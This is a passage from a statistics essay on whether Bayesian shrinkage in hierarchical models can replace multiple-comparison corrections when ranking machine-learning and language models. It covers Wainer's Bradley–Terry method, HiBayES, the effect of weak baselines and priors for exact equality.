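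In practice, δ₀ and the variances have to be estimated. Corani and colleagues simulated this with true differences of about 0.005 on some datasets and 0.02 on others. The mean squared error was 0.00036 without shrinkage. With shrinkage, it was 0.00017 for five datasets and 0.00012 for fifty. The formula would give an error of about 0.00005 if δ₀ and the variances were known, so having to estimate them reduced the gain from shrinkage.

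This kind of pooling addresses one multiple-comparisons problem. Finding which of 54 datasets classifier A beats classifier B on requires 54 comparisons, and shrinkage makes those comparisons more cautious. But if researchers test 45 pairs of models separately, the results for one pair don't affect the results for the other 44.

### A range of practical equivalence

The hierarchical t-test also has a range of practical equivalence, which covers differences around zero that are too small to matter. Corani and colleagues set it at one percentage point of accuracy in either direction, while noting that no choice is uniquely correct. They ask which outcome is most likely on a new dataset: model A is better by more than a point, model B is better by more than a point, or the difference falls within the range. They make a claim if the posterior probability of one outcome exceeds 95%.

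This allows researchers to claim that two classifiers are practically equivalent, which an ordinary significance test can't do. In simulations with 50 datasets and a true average difference of half a point, the Wilcoxon test found a significant difference about 25% of the time. The hierarchical test never did, and it found the classifiers practically equivalent about 40% of the time. It had less power than the Wilcoxon test when the true difference was just outside the range, but about the same power once the difference exceeded two points. Each simulation compared only one pair of classifiers.

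In their 2017 tutorial *Time for a Change*, Benavoli and colleagues applied the same hierarchical test to all ten pairs of five classifiers on 54 datasets. Wilcoxon tests found three significant differences, with or without Bonferroni's correction. The hierarchical test confirmed only one of them, between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes. For naive Bayes and AODE, another of its extensions, the Wilcoxon p-value was about 0.000001, but the hierarchical test gave only a 72% probability of a practical difference. The third was between two versions of a decision tree. One version won consistently, but by such tiny margins that the hierarchical test found the two practically equivalent.

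In their tutorial, Benavoli and colleagues repeat the argument by Gelman and colleagues that a hierarchical model covering all the classifiers would make comparisons more cautious, but they don't build one. They write that this "may be a direction to pursue in future research" and rely on the range of practical equivalence to limit false claims.

How well that works depends on the number of datasets. Suppose ten models are equally good, the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 0.03 across datasets, and researchers claim a difference when they are 95% sure that the average difference exceeds 0.01 in a particular direction. Among the 45 pairs, we would expect about 0.003 false claims with 50 datasets and about 0.8 with five. Without the range, the same 95% rule would produce about 4.5 in either case. The range therefore helps even with five datasets, but false claims remain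 likely because its limits are then less than one standard error from zero. These figures assume a flat prior and a known standard deviation, and they concern the average difference rather than the most likely outcome on a new dataset.

### Wainer's model of wins and abilities

Wainer built a hierarchical model that does pool across models. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which people also use to rate chess players and sports teams. Each machine-learning model gets an ability β, and the probability that model i beats model j on a dataset is

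e^(βᵢ) / (e^(βᵢ) + e^(βⱼ)).

Two models with equal abilities each win half the time. If their abilities differ by 1, the better one wins 73% of the time. The full hierarchical model is:

- Wins of i over j ~ Binomial(number of datasets on which both ran, the probability above)
- βᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ)
- σ ~ LogNormal(0, 0.5)

The middle line is the common prior on abilities, which produces the shrinkage. Its σ is the spread between models. The last line is the prior for σ, centred on 1.

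A computer program draws thousands of sets of abilities from the posterior, and researchers estimate the probability that A is better than B as the share of draws in which A has the higher ability. They can use any metric, because only the winner on each dataset matters. A model that failed to run on some datasets can still be included, with fewer results. Wainer gives each model half of the ties, rounded up, so a pair with one tie on 20 datasets ends up with 21 results.

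His main example compares five classifiers on 20 datasets, including two gradient boosting programs (XGBoost and LightGBM), a support vector machine (SVM), and linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

| Pair (better one first) | Wins, with ties shared | Estimated win rate | Probability that the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost and LightGBM | 10–11 | 51% | 0.56 |
| LightGBM and SVM | 11–10 | 55% | 0.77 |
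| XGBoost and SVM | 12–9 | 56% | 0.82 |
| LDA and decision tree | 14–7 | 66% | 0.99 |
| SVM and LDA | 15–5 | 66% | 0.99 |
| LightGBM and LDA | 14–7 | 71% | 1.00 |
| XGBoost and LDA | 15–6 | 72% | 1.00 |
| SVM and decision tree | 15–6 | 79% | 1.00 |
| LightGBM and decision tree | 19–2 | 82% | 1.00 |
| XGBoost and decision tree | 19–2 | 83% | 1.00 |

XGBoost ranks above LightGBM, even though it lost slightly more often than it won when the two were compared directly, because it did better against the other three models. The comparison of two models therefore depends on which others are included, as it does in the Nemenyi test. In an example by Benavoli and colleagues, A and B each win ten datasets, but three other models fall between them only where B wins. Wainer's method would also give B a clearly higher ability in this case.

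Wainer also defines the range of practical equivalence as a win rate between 45% and 55%. Researchers can claim equivalence if at least 95% of the posterior lies in this range, but few comparisons have enough data for that. A single pair of models would need about 380 datasets, with the wins split evenly between them. In the table above, the probability that XGBoost and LightGBM are equivalent is only 0.49.

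### More differences than the Nemenyi and Wilcoxon tests

Wainer compares his method with significance tests by counting a difference as "significant" if the probability that one model is better is at least 0.95. He reports that five of the ten pairs of models meet this threshold, while the Nemenyi test finds three significant differences and Wilcoxon tests with Hochberg's correction find two. But seven pairs in his table meet the threshold. The five he counts have probabilities that round to 1.00, and he leaves out two at 0.99.

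He then repeated the comparison on random subsets of 16 classifiers and 132 datasets. For example, he drew five classifiers and 20 datasets ten times, which gave 100 pairs of classifiers. "Extra" differences are those that only his method found, and "missed" differences are those that only the other test found.

| Models | Datasets | Pairs | Extra, against Nemenyi | Missed, against Nemenyi | Extra, against Wilcoxon | Missed, against Wilcoxon |
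|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| 10 | 50 | 450 | 187 | 0 | 126 | 6 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 16 | 132 | 120 | 41 | 0 | 21 | 1 |

Wainer concludes that his method is more powerful, but that follows only if the extra differences it finds are real, and nobody knows which of these classifiers truly differ. Labeling every pair as different would also produce many extra differences, without missing any real ones.

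The cut-off also favours his method. It is one-sided, like the rule Gelman and colleagues used for US states, so it corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 0.10, while the other tests used 0.05. In the main example, the stricter cut-off of 0.975 would make no difference, because all seven pairs have a probability of at least 0.99. But those probabilities are probably too high.

### Why confidence rises when more models are included

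Wainer compared three randomly chosen classifiers on 20 datasets, once on their own and once with all 16 classifiers in the analysis. He did this 40 times. The estimated win rates differed by only 0.006 on average, but the probabilities that one classifier was better than another tended to be higher with all 16. Adding models usually makes significance tests less likely to detect a difference, and Wainer calls the direction of this effect surprising.

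Some increase is legitimate, because results against shared opponents provide indirect evidence about how two models compare. But most of it probably comes from counting the same evidence several times. The binomial formula treats every pair's result on every dataset as independent, but a model that happens to do badly on one dataset loses to most of the other models at once. With 20 datasets, three models give 60 results and 16 models give 2,400, though the number of datasets hasn't changed.

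We can work out the size of this error when all the models are equal. If the results on a dataset were independent coin tosses, the gap between two models' average ranks over N datasets would have variance

k/(2N).

But the results have to fit into a single ordering of the models. If A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. If every ordering is equally likely, the true variance is the one that the Nemenyi test uses,

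k(k+1)/(6N).

The true variance is (k+1)/3 times as large, so Wainer's method underestimates the standard error by a factor of √((k+1)/3). The factor is 1.15 for three models, 1.41 for five, 1.91 for ten and 2.38 for sixteen.

When models have equal ability, increasing their number from three to sixteen should reduce the standard error of the difference in ability between two of them by about 11%. If independence is assumed, the reduction is 57%.

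The main example fits this explanation closely. The next table gives the gap between each pair's average ranks, calculated from the wins and ties and measured in standard errors. It also gives two probabilities for each gap, one based on the correct standard error for equal models and the other on a standard error 1.41 times smaller.

| Pair | Gap in standard errors | Probability, correct standard error | Probability, smaller standard error | Wainer's probability |
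|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost and LightGBM | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| LightGBM and SVM | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost and SVM | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LDA and decision tree | 1.55 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SVM and LDA | 1.70 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LightGBM and LDA | 2.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| XGBoost and LDA | 2.35 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The remaining three pairs have gaps of more than three standard errors and round to 1.00 in every column.)

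A calculation with the smaller standard error and no shrinkage reproduces Wainer's probabilities almost exactly. Shrinkage has little effect here because the five abilities vary by about three times their standard error. So in this example, Wainer's method works much like a rank test with no correction for multiple comparisons and a standard error that is too small.

This also shows where the extra differences come from. The Nemenyi test requires a gap of 2.73 standard errors and finds three differences. Without a correction, the required gap would be 1.96 and it would find five. The one-sided cut-off lowers the required gap to 1.645, which adds a sixth. The seventh, between LDA and the decision tree, passes only because of the smaller standard error. LDA won 13 of the 19 datasets where the two did not tie, which gives a p-value of 0.17 in a sign test.

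The standard error in the Nemenyi test is usually too large when models differ, as these five probably do, so the real exaggeration may be smaller than 1.41. The exaggeration would matter most when the models are equal. With 16 equal models, the scatter in observed abilities would be about 2.4 times as wide as the method assumes would occur by chance. The method would attribute most of this scatter to real differences and shrink the abilities only slightly. By a rough calculation, over 40% of the pairs would then reach the 0.95 cut-off.

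Researchers can avoid this problem and still pool across models. The normal hierarchical model uses only one average score per model on each dataset, so it doesn't inflate the amount of evidence. Researchers who prefer to analyze wins can treat each dataset's complete ranking of the models as one observation, or resample whole datasets to measure the uncertainty, as Rua and colleagues did with programming problems in *PerfArena*.

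### Predictions on new datasets

Wainer also tested his method's predictions. For each comparison, he drew ten datasets that he hadn't used before and recorded how often each classifier beat each of the others. The observed win rate fell inside the method's 90% interval in only 39% of cases for five models and 20 datasets, 33% for ten models and 50 datasets, and 40% for five models and 100 datasets. He concludes that the intervals are too narrow.

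The intervals may well be too narrow, since the method counts evidence several times. But this test would have made even perfect intervals look bad, because a win rate from ten datasets is very noisy. For example, SVM has an estimated win rate of 66% against LDA, with an 89% interval from 56% to 77%. The observed rate on ten new datasets can only be a multiple of 10%, so it falls inside the interval only if SVM wins six or seven times. If the true rate is exactly 66%, the probability of that is 49%.

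With 50 or 100 datasets, the intervals are narrower and may contain only one possible result. Even a perfect estimate would then match the observed rate only about 25% to 40% of the time. Noise in the ten test datasets could therefore explain most of the shortfall. The increase in confidence with 16 models is better evidence that the method is overconfident.

Wainer's check of the probabilities has the same problem. Among pairs with a probability of at least 0.9, he calculated how many of the favoured classifiers should win on more of the ten new datasets than they lost on.

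| Models | Datasets | Expected to come out ahead | Actually came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 75 | 64 |
| 10 | 50 | 395 | 361 |
| 5 | 100 | 47 | 45 |

The slight overconfidence apparent in these results could be noise, because the better classifier doesn't always lead after ten datasets. For example, a classifier that wins on 65% of datasets in the long run is certainly better, but it wins a majority of ten only about 75% of the time. Researchers could separate overconfidence from noise by simulating models with known abilities or by holding back far more than ten datasets.

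Wainer also suggests that researchers who are comfortable with Bayesian results claim a difference when the estimated win rate is above 70%. The estimated rates barely depend on the number of models in the analysis, so this rule avoids the overconfidence that grows with that number. But the threshold is the same for 20 datasets as for 100, and a high estimate is more likely to be due to chance with 20, so the rule is best used with a measure of uncertainty.

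### Hierarchical models for evaluating language models

Developers of language-model evaluations have recently adopted hierarchical models too, partly because some tests have become expensive. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The researchers note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run, and designed HiBayES to work even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

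HiBayES usually treats each answer as correct or incorrect and models the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of effects, such as those of the language model, the subject area and the prompt. Repeated attempts are grouped by question, questions by subdomain, and subdomains by domain, such as reasoning or coding. The framework can pool information at each level, so that a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another.

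The need to adjust for multiple comparisons depends on whether the effects being compared come from a common distribution with an estimated spread. In a table comparing HiBayES with t-tests, Luettgau and colleagues write that no adjustment is needed because a single statistical model estimates all the parameters at once. That reason is insufficient, because repeated-measures ANOVA also estimates every machine-learning model's average at once, and researchers still need Tukey's test or another correction to compare the pairs.

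Suppose researchers compare ten language models on four domains. The gaps between the language models' overall scores shrink only if the effects of the language models have a common distribution. If only the domain effects have one, the 45 comparisons between language models carry the usual risk of false claims. To compare two language models on each domain separately, researchers would also want to pool the differences across domains, as Corani and colleagues do across datasets. HiBayES can fit any of these designs, so whether an analysis needs a correction depends on what its users choose to pool. They can check by simulating equally good language models on the same tasks and counting how often the analysis finds a difference.

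As another safeguard, researchers using HiBayES claim a difference between two models only if the models' intervals don't overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends the same rule for a simpler Bayesian method, whose prior describes the possible outcomes on each question. If the 95% intervals are equally wide and the errors are independent, the intervals separate only when the difference between the two scores is more than 2.77 times its standard error. That corresponds to a p-value of 0.0056, about the threshold Bonferroni's correction would set for nine comparisons.

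The rule is therefore about as strict as a correction for all pairs of five models, but it doesn't become stricter as researchers add more models. It is also needlessly strict when both models answer the same questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the required gap rises to 3.92 standard errors of the difference. Researchers would do better to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

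*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a software library for small evaluations. The library uses frequentist methods, such as significance tests and confidence intervals, rather than Bayesian ones, but the paper's tests of different intervals led to one recommendation that favours a Bayesian approach.

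## When can shrinkage not stand in for a correction?

Shrinkage and Bonferroni's correction give different guarantees. If the true scores are draws from the distribution that shrinkage assumes, then on average at most 2.5% of claims based on its 95% posterior intervals favour the worse model. Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of any false claim to 5%, whatever the true scores are.

The first guarantee can hold while the second fails. Suppose researchers analyze 100 leaderboards of ten models each, always assuming that τ = 3s. This is correct for 99 of them, which yield about 23 claims each, and about eight of those claims in total favour the worse model. The last leaderboard contains ten copies of one model, so any claim it produces is false, and it has a 55% chance of producing at least one. Over all 100 leaderboards, about ten of 2,290 claims are wrong, or 0.4%. But someone who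 reads only the last leaderboard still faces the 55% risk, which Bonferroni's correction would have kept below 5%.

Researchers can also use the posterior to limit the chance of any error in a set of claims. They draw many sets of true scores from it, count the draws that contradict at least one claim, and drop the weakest claims until fewer than 5% of the draws contradict any remaining claim. *Bayesian ranking and selection with applications to field studies* (2022) presents an algorithm with this aim, because a well-known Bayesian procedure by Gu and Koenker was designed only to limit a form of the false discovery rate. Limiting errors this way still relies on the prior. It wouldn't have helped with the ten copies, since a single claim passes whenever its own posterior probability of error is below 5%.

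### Estimating the spread from a few models

A hierarchical model usually estimates τ from the scores it is analyzing, so that estimate could reflect the unusual similarity of ten copies' scores. How well this works depends on the number of models.

The variance of the observed scores is τ² + s² on average. The simplest estimate of τ² is therefore the observed variance minus s², or zero if the result is negative. With ten models and τ = s, the observed variance will usually be between 0.6s² and 4.2s², which puts the estimate of τ between zero and 1.8s. The next table shows how often it is exactly zero, assuming normally distributed scores and a known s.

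| Models (k) | All models equal (τ = 0) | τ = s/2 | τ = s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 48% | 26% |
| 10 | 56% | 38% | 12% |
| 20 | 54% | 29% | 4% |

The estimate of τ, the standard deviation of the models' true scores, can be zero. If researchers treat that estimate as the true value, every score shrinks all the way to the common mean and the posterior standard deviation is also zero. The analysis would then imply that all the models are exactly equal, with no uncertainty. In the eight SAT coaching experiments, for example, the estimate of τ is zero because the estimated effects vary less than their standard errors alone would lead us to expect.

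The usual remedy is to give τ its own prior and average over its plausible values. With few models, the results depend heavily on this prior. Suppose five models have scores whose variance is exactly s², so the simple estimate of τ is zero. With a flat prior on τ, the posterior median is about 0.8s, and there is a 5% chance that τ is above 2.9s. A prior concentrated near zero would give much smaller values of τ and much more shrinkage. A flat prior doesn't work with only two models. With k models, the likelihood of a large τ falls in proportion to 1/τ^(k−1), which is too slow when k is 2 for the posterior probabilities to add up to 1.

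Using a single estimate rather than an average also affects the rate of false claims. If ten models are equal and s is known, a rough calculation gives a family-wise error rate of about 7% for the single estimate and about 2% for averaging with a flat prior. So a hierarchical model can control false claims well when all the models are equal, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Zweifel (2018), in *Using Bayesian Multilevel Models to Control for Multiplicity among Means*, simulated comparisons of 10, 20 or 40 group means with a fixed benchmark. When every true mean equalled the benchmark, the hierarchical models kept the error rate at 5% with many groups but not with few. They also had more power than traditional corrections with many groups.

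The failure of shrinkage with few groups may not apply to comparisons between two models. Shrinkage moves the group means towards their common mean, which can differ from the benchmark by chance, but the common mean cancels when two models are compared. The variance between groups is still hard to estimate in these comparisons when there are few groups. When the true variance was 0.176, estimates from 10 groups averaged 0.141 with a standard deviation of 0.099, and estimates from 40 groups averaged 0.170 with a standard deviation of 0.047.

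### How weak baselines loosen the comparison among leaders

The normal hierarchical model uses one τ for all the evaluated models. This is reasonable if they look like draws from a single bell curve, but many comparisons contain a group of close competitors and a few old or simple baselines.

Suppose eight leading models have equal true scores, and s is 1 point. If researchers analyze only these eight, the chance of a false claim is a few percent, about the same as with ten equal models. The next table shows what happens when they add baselines. In the table, τ is the standard deviation of the true scores and is assumed to be known without error.

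| Baselines added | Between-model spread (τ) | Lead that two leaders need for a claim | Chance of a false claim among the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 3 points lower | 1.0 | 3.9 points | 10% |
| One, 10 points lower | 3.3 | 2.9 points | 45% |
| Three, 10 points lower | 4.7 | 2.8 points | 48% |

Without shrinkage or correction, the chance would be 51%, so a single very weak baseline removes nearly all the protection that shrinkage gives. Because the baseline introduces a 10-point difference between models, the hierarchical model allows for large differences among the leaders too. Bonferroni's correction would keep the chance below 4% in every row, and it becomes stricter with each added model.

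Like the Nemenyi test, shrinkage makes the comparison of two models depend on which other models are in the table. Adding an outdated baseline makes a small lead over a strong competitor look more convincing, so researchers could exploit this, even without meaning to.

Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019), in *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, simulated this kind of mixture. They generated data for 5, 10 or 20 groups. Most of the group means differed, but two, four or eight pairs were exactly equal. They also varied the spread of the means, the number of observations and how evenly the observations were divided among the groups, which gave 2,016 scenarios with 100 runs each. They counted a difference between two groups as a claim when its 95% posterior interval excluded zero.

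The family-wise error rate was above 5% in about 73% of the scenarios, although it was never higher than without the hierarchical model. The 73% depends on the choice of scenarios, and in two-thirds of them the group means varied at least as much as individual observations did, so there was little shrinkage. Also, with only 100 runs, a true rate of 5% could easily appear as 3% or 7%. But the pattern agrees with the baseline example, since pairs with equal means get almost no protection against false positives when the groups differ widely.

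Uneven data also raised the error rate, even when only a small share was missing. Leaderboards where some models lack scores on some datasets may have the same problem.

Ogle and colleagues propose an index of how strongly a hierarchical model pools its estimates, from 0 for no pooling to 1 for complete pooling. To calculate it, researchers fit the hierarchical model, a version that estimates every group separately, and a version that treats all groups as equal. In their simulations, an index of at least 0.65 was usually enough to keep the family-wise error rate below 5% with up to 20 groups.

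In a balanced comparison of models, the index is roughly the fraction of the distance to the mean that shrinkage moves each score. When the index is 0.65, claiming a difference between two models requires a classical z-score of about 3.3, almost the same as under Bonferroni's correction for ten models. By this rule, shrinkage can replace a correction for ten models only when it is already about as strict as that correction.

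One way to reduce the influence of weak baselines is to replace the normal prior with a heavy-tailed one, such as the Student distribution that Corani and colleagues used for differences across datasets. With this prior, an analyst can treat one very weak model as an exception and still infer that the others are close together. It may work less well when three of eleven models are weak baselines, because three are too many to be exceptions.

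Researchers can also use what they know about the evaluated models by adding group predictors to the hierarchical model. Gelman and colleagues note that estimates then move towards the values predicted for each group instead of towards one common mean. For a leaderboard, a predictor could be a model's size, its family, or whether it is a baseline. The predictor would then explain the 10-point gap between leaders and baselines, so the gap wouldn't raise τ.

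Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the scores. If they call the top eight scorers a family, those scores will be closer together than the scores of eight models chosen in advance. The estimate of τ would then be too low, and shrinkage would pull the estimates for truly different models too close together. Two or three models are also too few to estimate the spread within a family well, but families that are similar enough can share one estimate.

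### Five datasets are still five datasets

Shrinkage also depends on the standard error, s. A hierarchical model estimates how much of the observed spread is real by comparing that spread with s, so if s is too small, the model counts noise as real differences.

Suppose ten models are equally good, but researchers use an s that is half its true value. The observed variance is then about four times what they expect from noise, and they attribute three-quarters of it to real differences. Among the 45 pairs of models, they would falsely claim about 12 differences with shrinkage, 5 with Bonferroni's correction and 15 with no correction. No method works well here, but the wrong s harms shrinkage the most, since shrinkage would produce almost no false claims with the right one.

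Standard errors can easily be much too small if researchers treat every question as an independent observation. In Kotawala's comparison of two models on MMLU-Pro, allowing the gap to vary between subjects made the standard error more than five times as large. Wainer's model has the same kind of problem because it counts each pair's result as separate evidence.

More models can help estimate s, as in Tukey's test, but only if every model has the same amount of noise. If each pair of models has its own variance, the standard error estimated from five datasets will be less than half its true value about 9% of the time.

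Models from the same family also tend to do well on the same datasets. Suppose the ten models come from two families of five. There are 25 pairs with one model from each family, but only five observations of how the families compare, one from each dataset. If one family happens to suit the chosen datasets, all 25 comparisons will be wrong in the same direction. Adding a sixth model to each family would create 36 such pairs but add no evidence about new datasets.

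Shrinkage can't reveal differences that the datasets don't show. If a model fails badly on a type that makes up one in ten datasets, five randomly chosen datasets will include none of that type 59% of the time. A hierarchical model could then allow for such failures only through a prior assumption about how common they are.

### A prior for exact equality

The normal prior used in shrinkage is continuous, so the probability that two models are exactly equal is zero both before and after the data are observed. Bayesians who instead assign a positive probability to exact equality do need to account for the number of comparisons.

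Scott and Berger (2010), in *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, studied this in regression, where researchers want to know which of m possible variables help predict an outcome. The prior needs a value for p, the probability that a given variable has an effect, meaning that its coefficient is not exactly zero.

Setting p, the prior probability that each variable matters, to one half doesn't correct for many tests, even though it sounds neutral. With 100 variables, it means being nearly certain in advance that about half matter. Any other fixed value that doesn't depend on the number of tests, m, has the same weakness.

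Scott and Berger show that the adjustment comes from treating p as unknown and learning it from the data. If most variables appear useless, p falls, and every variable then needs stronger evidence. With a uniform prior on p, a particular set of j variables has prior probability

1 / ((m+1) × C(m, j)),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j variables from m. There is one way to choose no variables and m ways to choose one. The prior therefore favours the empty set over any particular single variable by a factor of m, which is 30 for 30 candidates and 60 for 60. The penalty for going from nine variables to ten is much smaller, at 2.1 for 30 candidates and 5.1 for 60.

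The simulated data for this test had ten real effects and a growing number of useless variables. The table shows how many variables had a posterior probability above one half.

| Useless variables | Real effects found, p = 1/2 | False positives, p = 1/2 | Real effects found, p learned | False positives, p learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 40 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
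| 90 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

This is one simulated dataset, so the exact counts don't matter much. But learning p clearly prevented the steady rise in false positives, and it reduced power much as a classical correction does. The posterior probability of one real variable, with a coefficient of −0.51, fell from 91% to 34% when the number of useless variables rose from 1 to 90.

The loss occurs because the share of real effects falls, not because there are more tests. If the number of real effects had grown in proportion to the number of tests, p would have stayed about the same. Similarly, in ordinary shrinkage, adding many nearly equal models lowers τ, which makes every comparison stricter.

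A single estimate of p can also fail in the same way as a single estimate of τ. Scott and Berger prove that if the data favour the empty set even slightly over every other set, the maximum-likelihood estimate of p is exactly zero. The analysis then gives 100% probability that no variable matters. If the data slightly favour the full set, the estimate is one, and the analysis gives 100% probability that every variable matters. Averaging over p avoids this.

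### From variables to groups of equal models

van den Bergh and Dablander (2022), in *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors*, apply this idea to comparisons between groups, which correspond to models here. They assign a prior probability to every way of sorting the groups into sets of equals. These are the same groupings that Bergmann and Hommel's procedure checks, and ten groups have 115,975 of them.

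If all groupings are treated as equally likely, which may seem neutral, the prior probability that all ten groups are equal is only 1 in 115,975. A better prior first spreads the probability over the number of inequalities, from zero to nine. If each number is equally likely, the prior probability that all ten groups are equal is 10%. The stricter version that van den Bergh and Dablander use in their applications raises it to 53%.

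In a simulation of two to ten equal groups with 100 observations each, a claim meant a posterior probability of a difference above one half. Treating all groupings as equally likely soon produced many false claims as the number of groups grew. Testing each pair separately without an adjustment also controlled false claims poorly. Priors on the number of inequalities controlled them well.

Control of false positives weakened when some of the groups really differed. The prior that made each number of inequalities equally likely looked best in the first simulation but did considerably worse in these mixed cases. Real differences between some groups make further differences seem more plausible, just as weak baselines do by raising τ. Stricter priors controlled false positives better but missed more real differences.

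Still, a prior for exact equality can describe the example with eight equal leaders and three baselines much better than a single bell curve can. It can group the leaders together and leave the baselines out, whereas a normal prior with a large τ doesn't make the leaders likely to be close. But two different models are almost never exactly equal. A reasonable compromise is a continuous prior with a narrow peak at zero and wide tails, which makes most differences likely to be tiny but allows a few large ones.

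### Is the guarantee worth keeping?

Lazic accepts that shrinkage lacks the theoretical guarantee of a correction, but thinks the loss is small because researchers rarely know how many tests to correct for. He prefers an approximate error rate that researchers actually achieve to an exact one that doesn't apply to their study.

The argument for using shrinkage instead of a correction is weaker when researchers compare all 45 pairs in a fixed table of ten models, because the set of tests is then clear. Shrinkage also doesn't fully solve the problem of unreported tests. If a developer tries many similar variants and publishes only the best, the published score is probably too high, but shrinkage will barely lower it on a leaderboard of very different models.

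Lazic also acknowledges that the spread is hard to estimate from few comparisons, and recommends hierarchical models when there are a moderate number. When there are only a few, he suggests simulating experiments with no real differences, counting the false positives, and narrowing the prior until few enough remain.

For all pairs of ten models with a known s, a family-wise error rate of 5% requires τ = 0.79s, and two models then need a classical z-score of 3.16 to be declared different. This is the exact critical value for the widest gap among ten equal models, so using the tuned prior leads to the same claims as a classical correction. For twenty models, τ must fall to 0.66s, and the required z-score rises to 3.54. Because τ is fixed, the 5% limit also holds for any set of true scores, even when weak baselines are included.

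Shrinkage reduces real differences by the same proportion as differences due to chance. With τ = 0.79s, each score keeps 38% of its distance from the mean, so a baseline that is truly 10 points worse than another model would appear less than 4 points worse. A fixed prior narrow enough to guarantee the error rate can therefore give badly wrong estimates when the models differ widely. Researchers could use that prior to decide which claims to make and a better-fitting one to estimate the differences.

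Corrections also have a hidden drawback, because a list of corrected p-values doesn't show how many real differences the tests missed. Shrinkage relies more heavily on a statistical model, as Gelman and colleagues acknowledge of their approach, but researchers can at least partly check the model's assumptions. A plot of the scores will often show whether some of the evaluated models stand apart from the rest. However, ten scores are too few to distinguish a normal distribution from a heavy-tailed one, and five datasets are too few to show how often unusual datasets occur.

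Simulation is a more direct check, but simulating only equal models isn't enough, because shrinkage works best in that case. Researchers should keep the baselines and the real data layout, including missing scores, and make only the leading models equal. They can then count how often the analysis finds a difference among those leading models.
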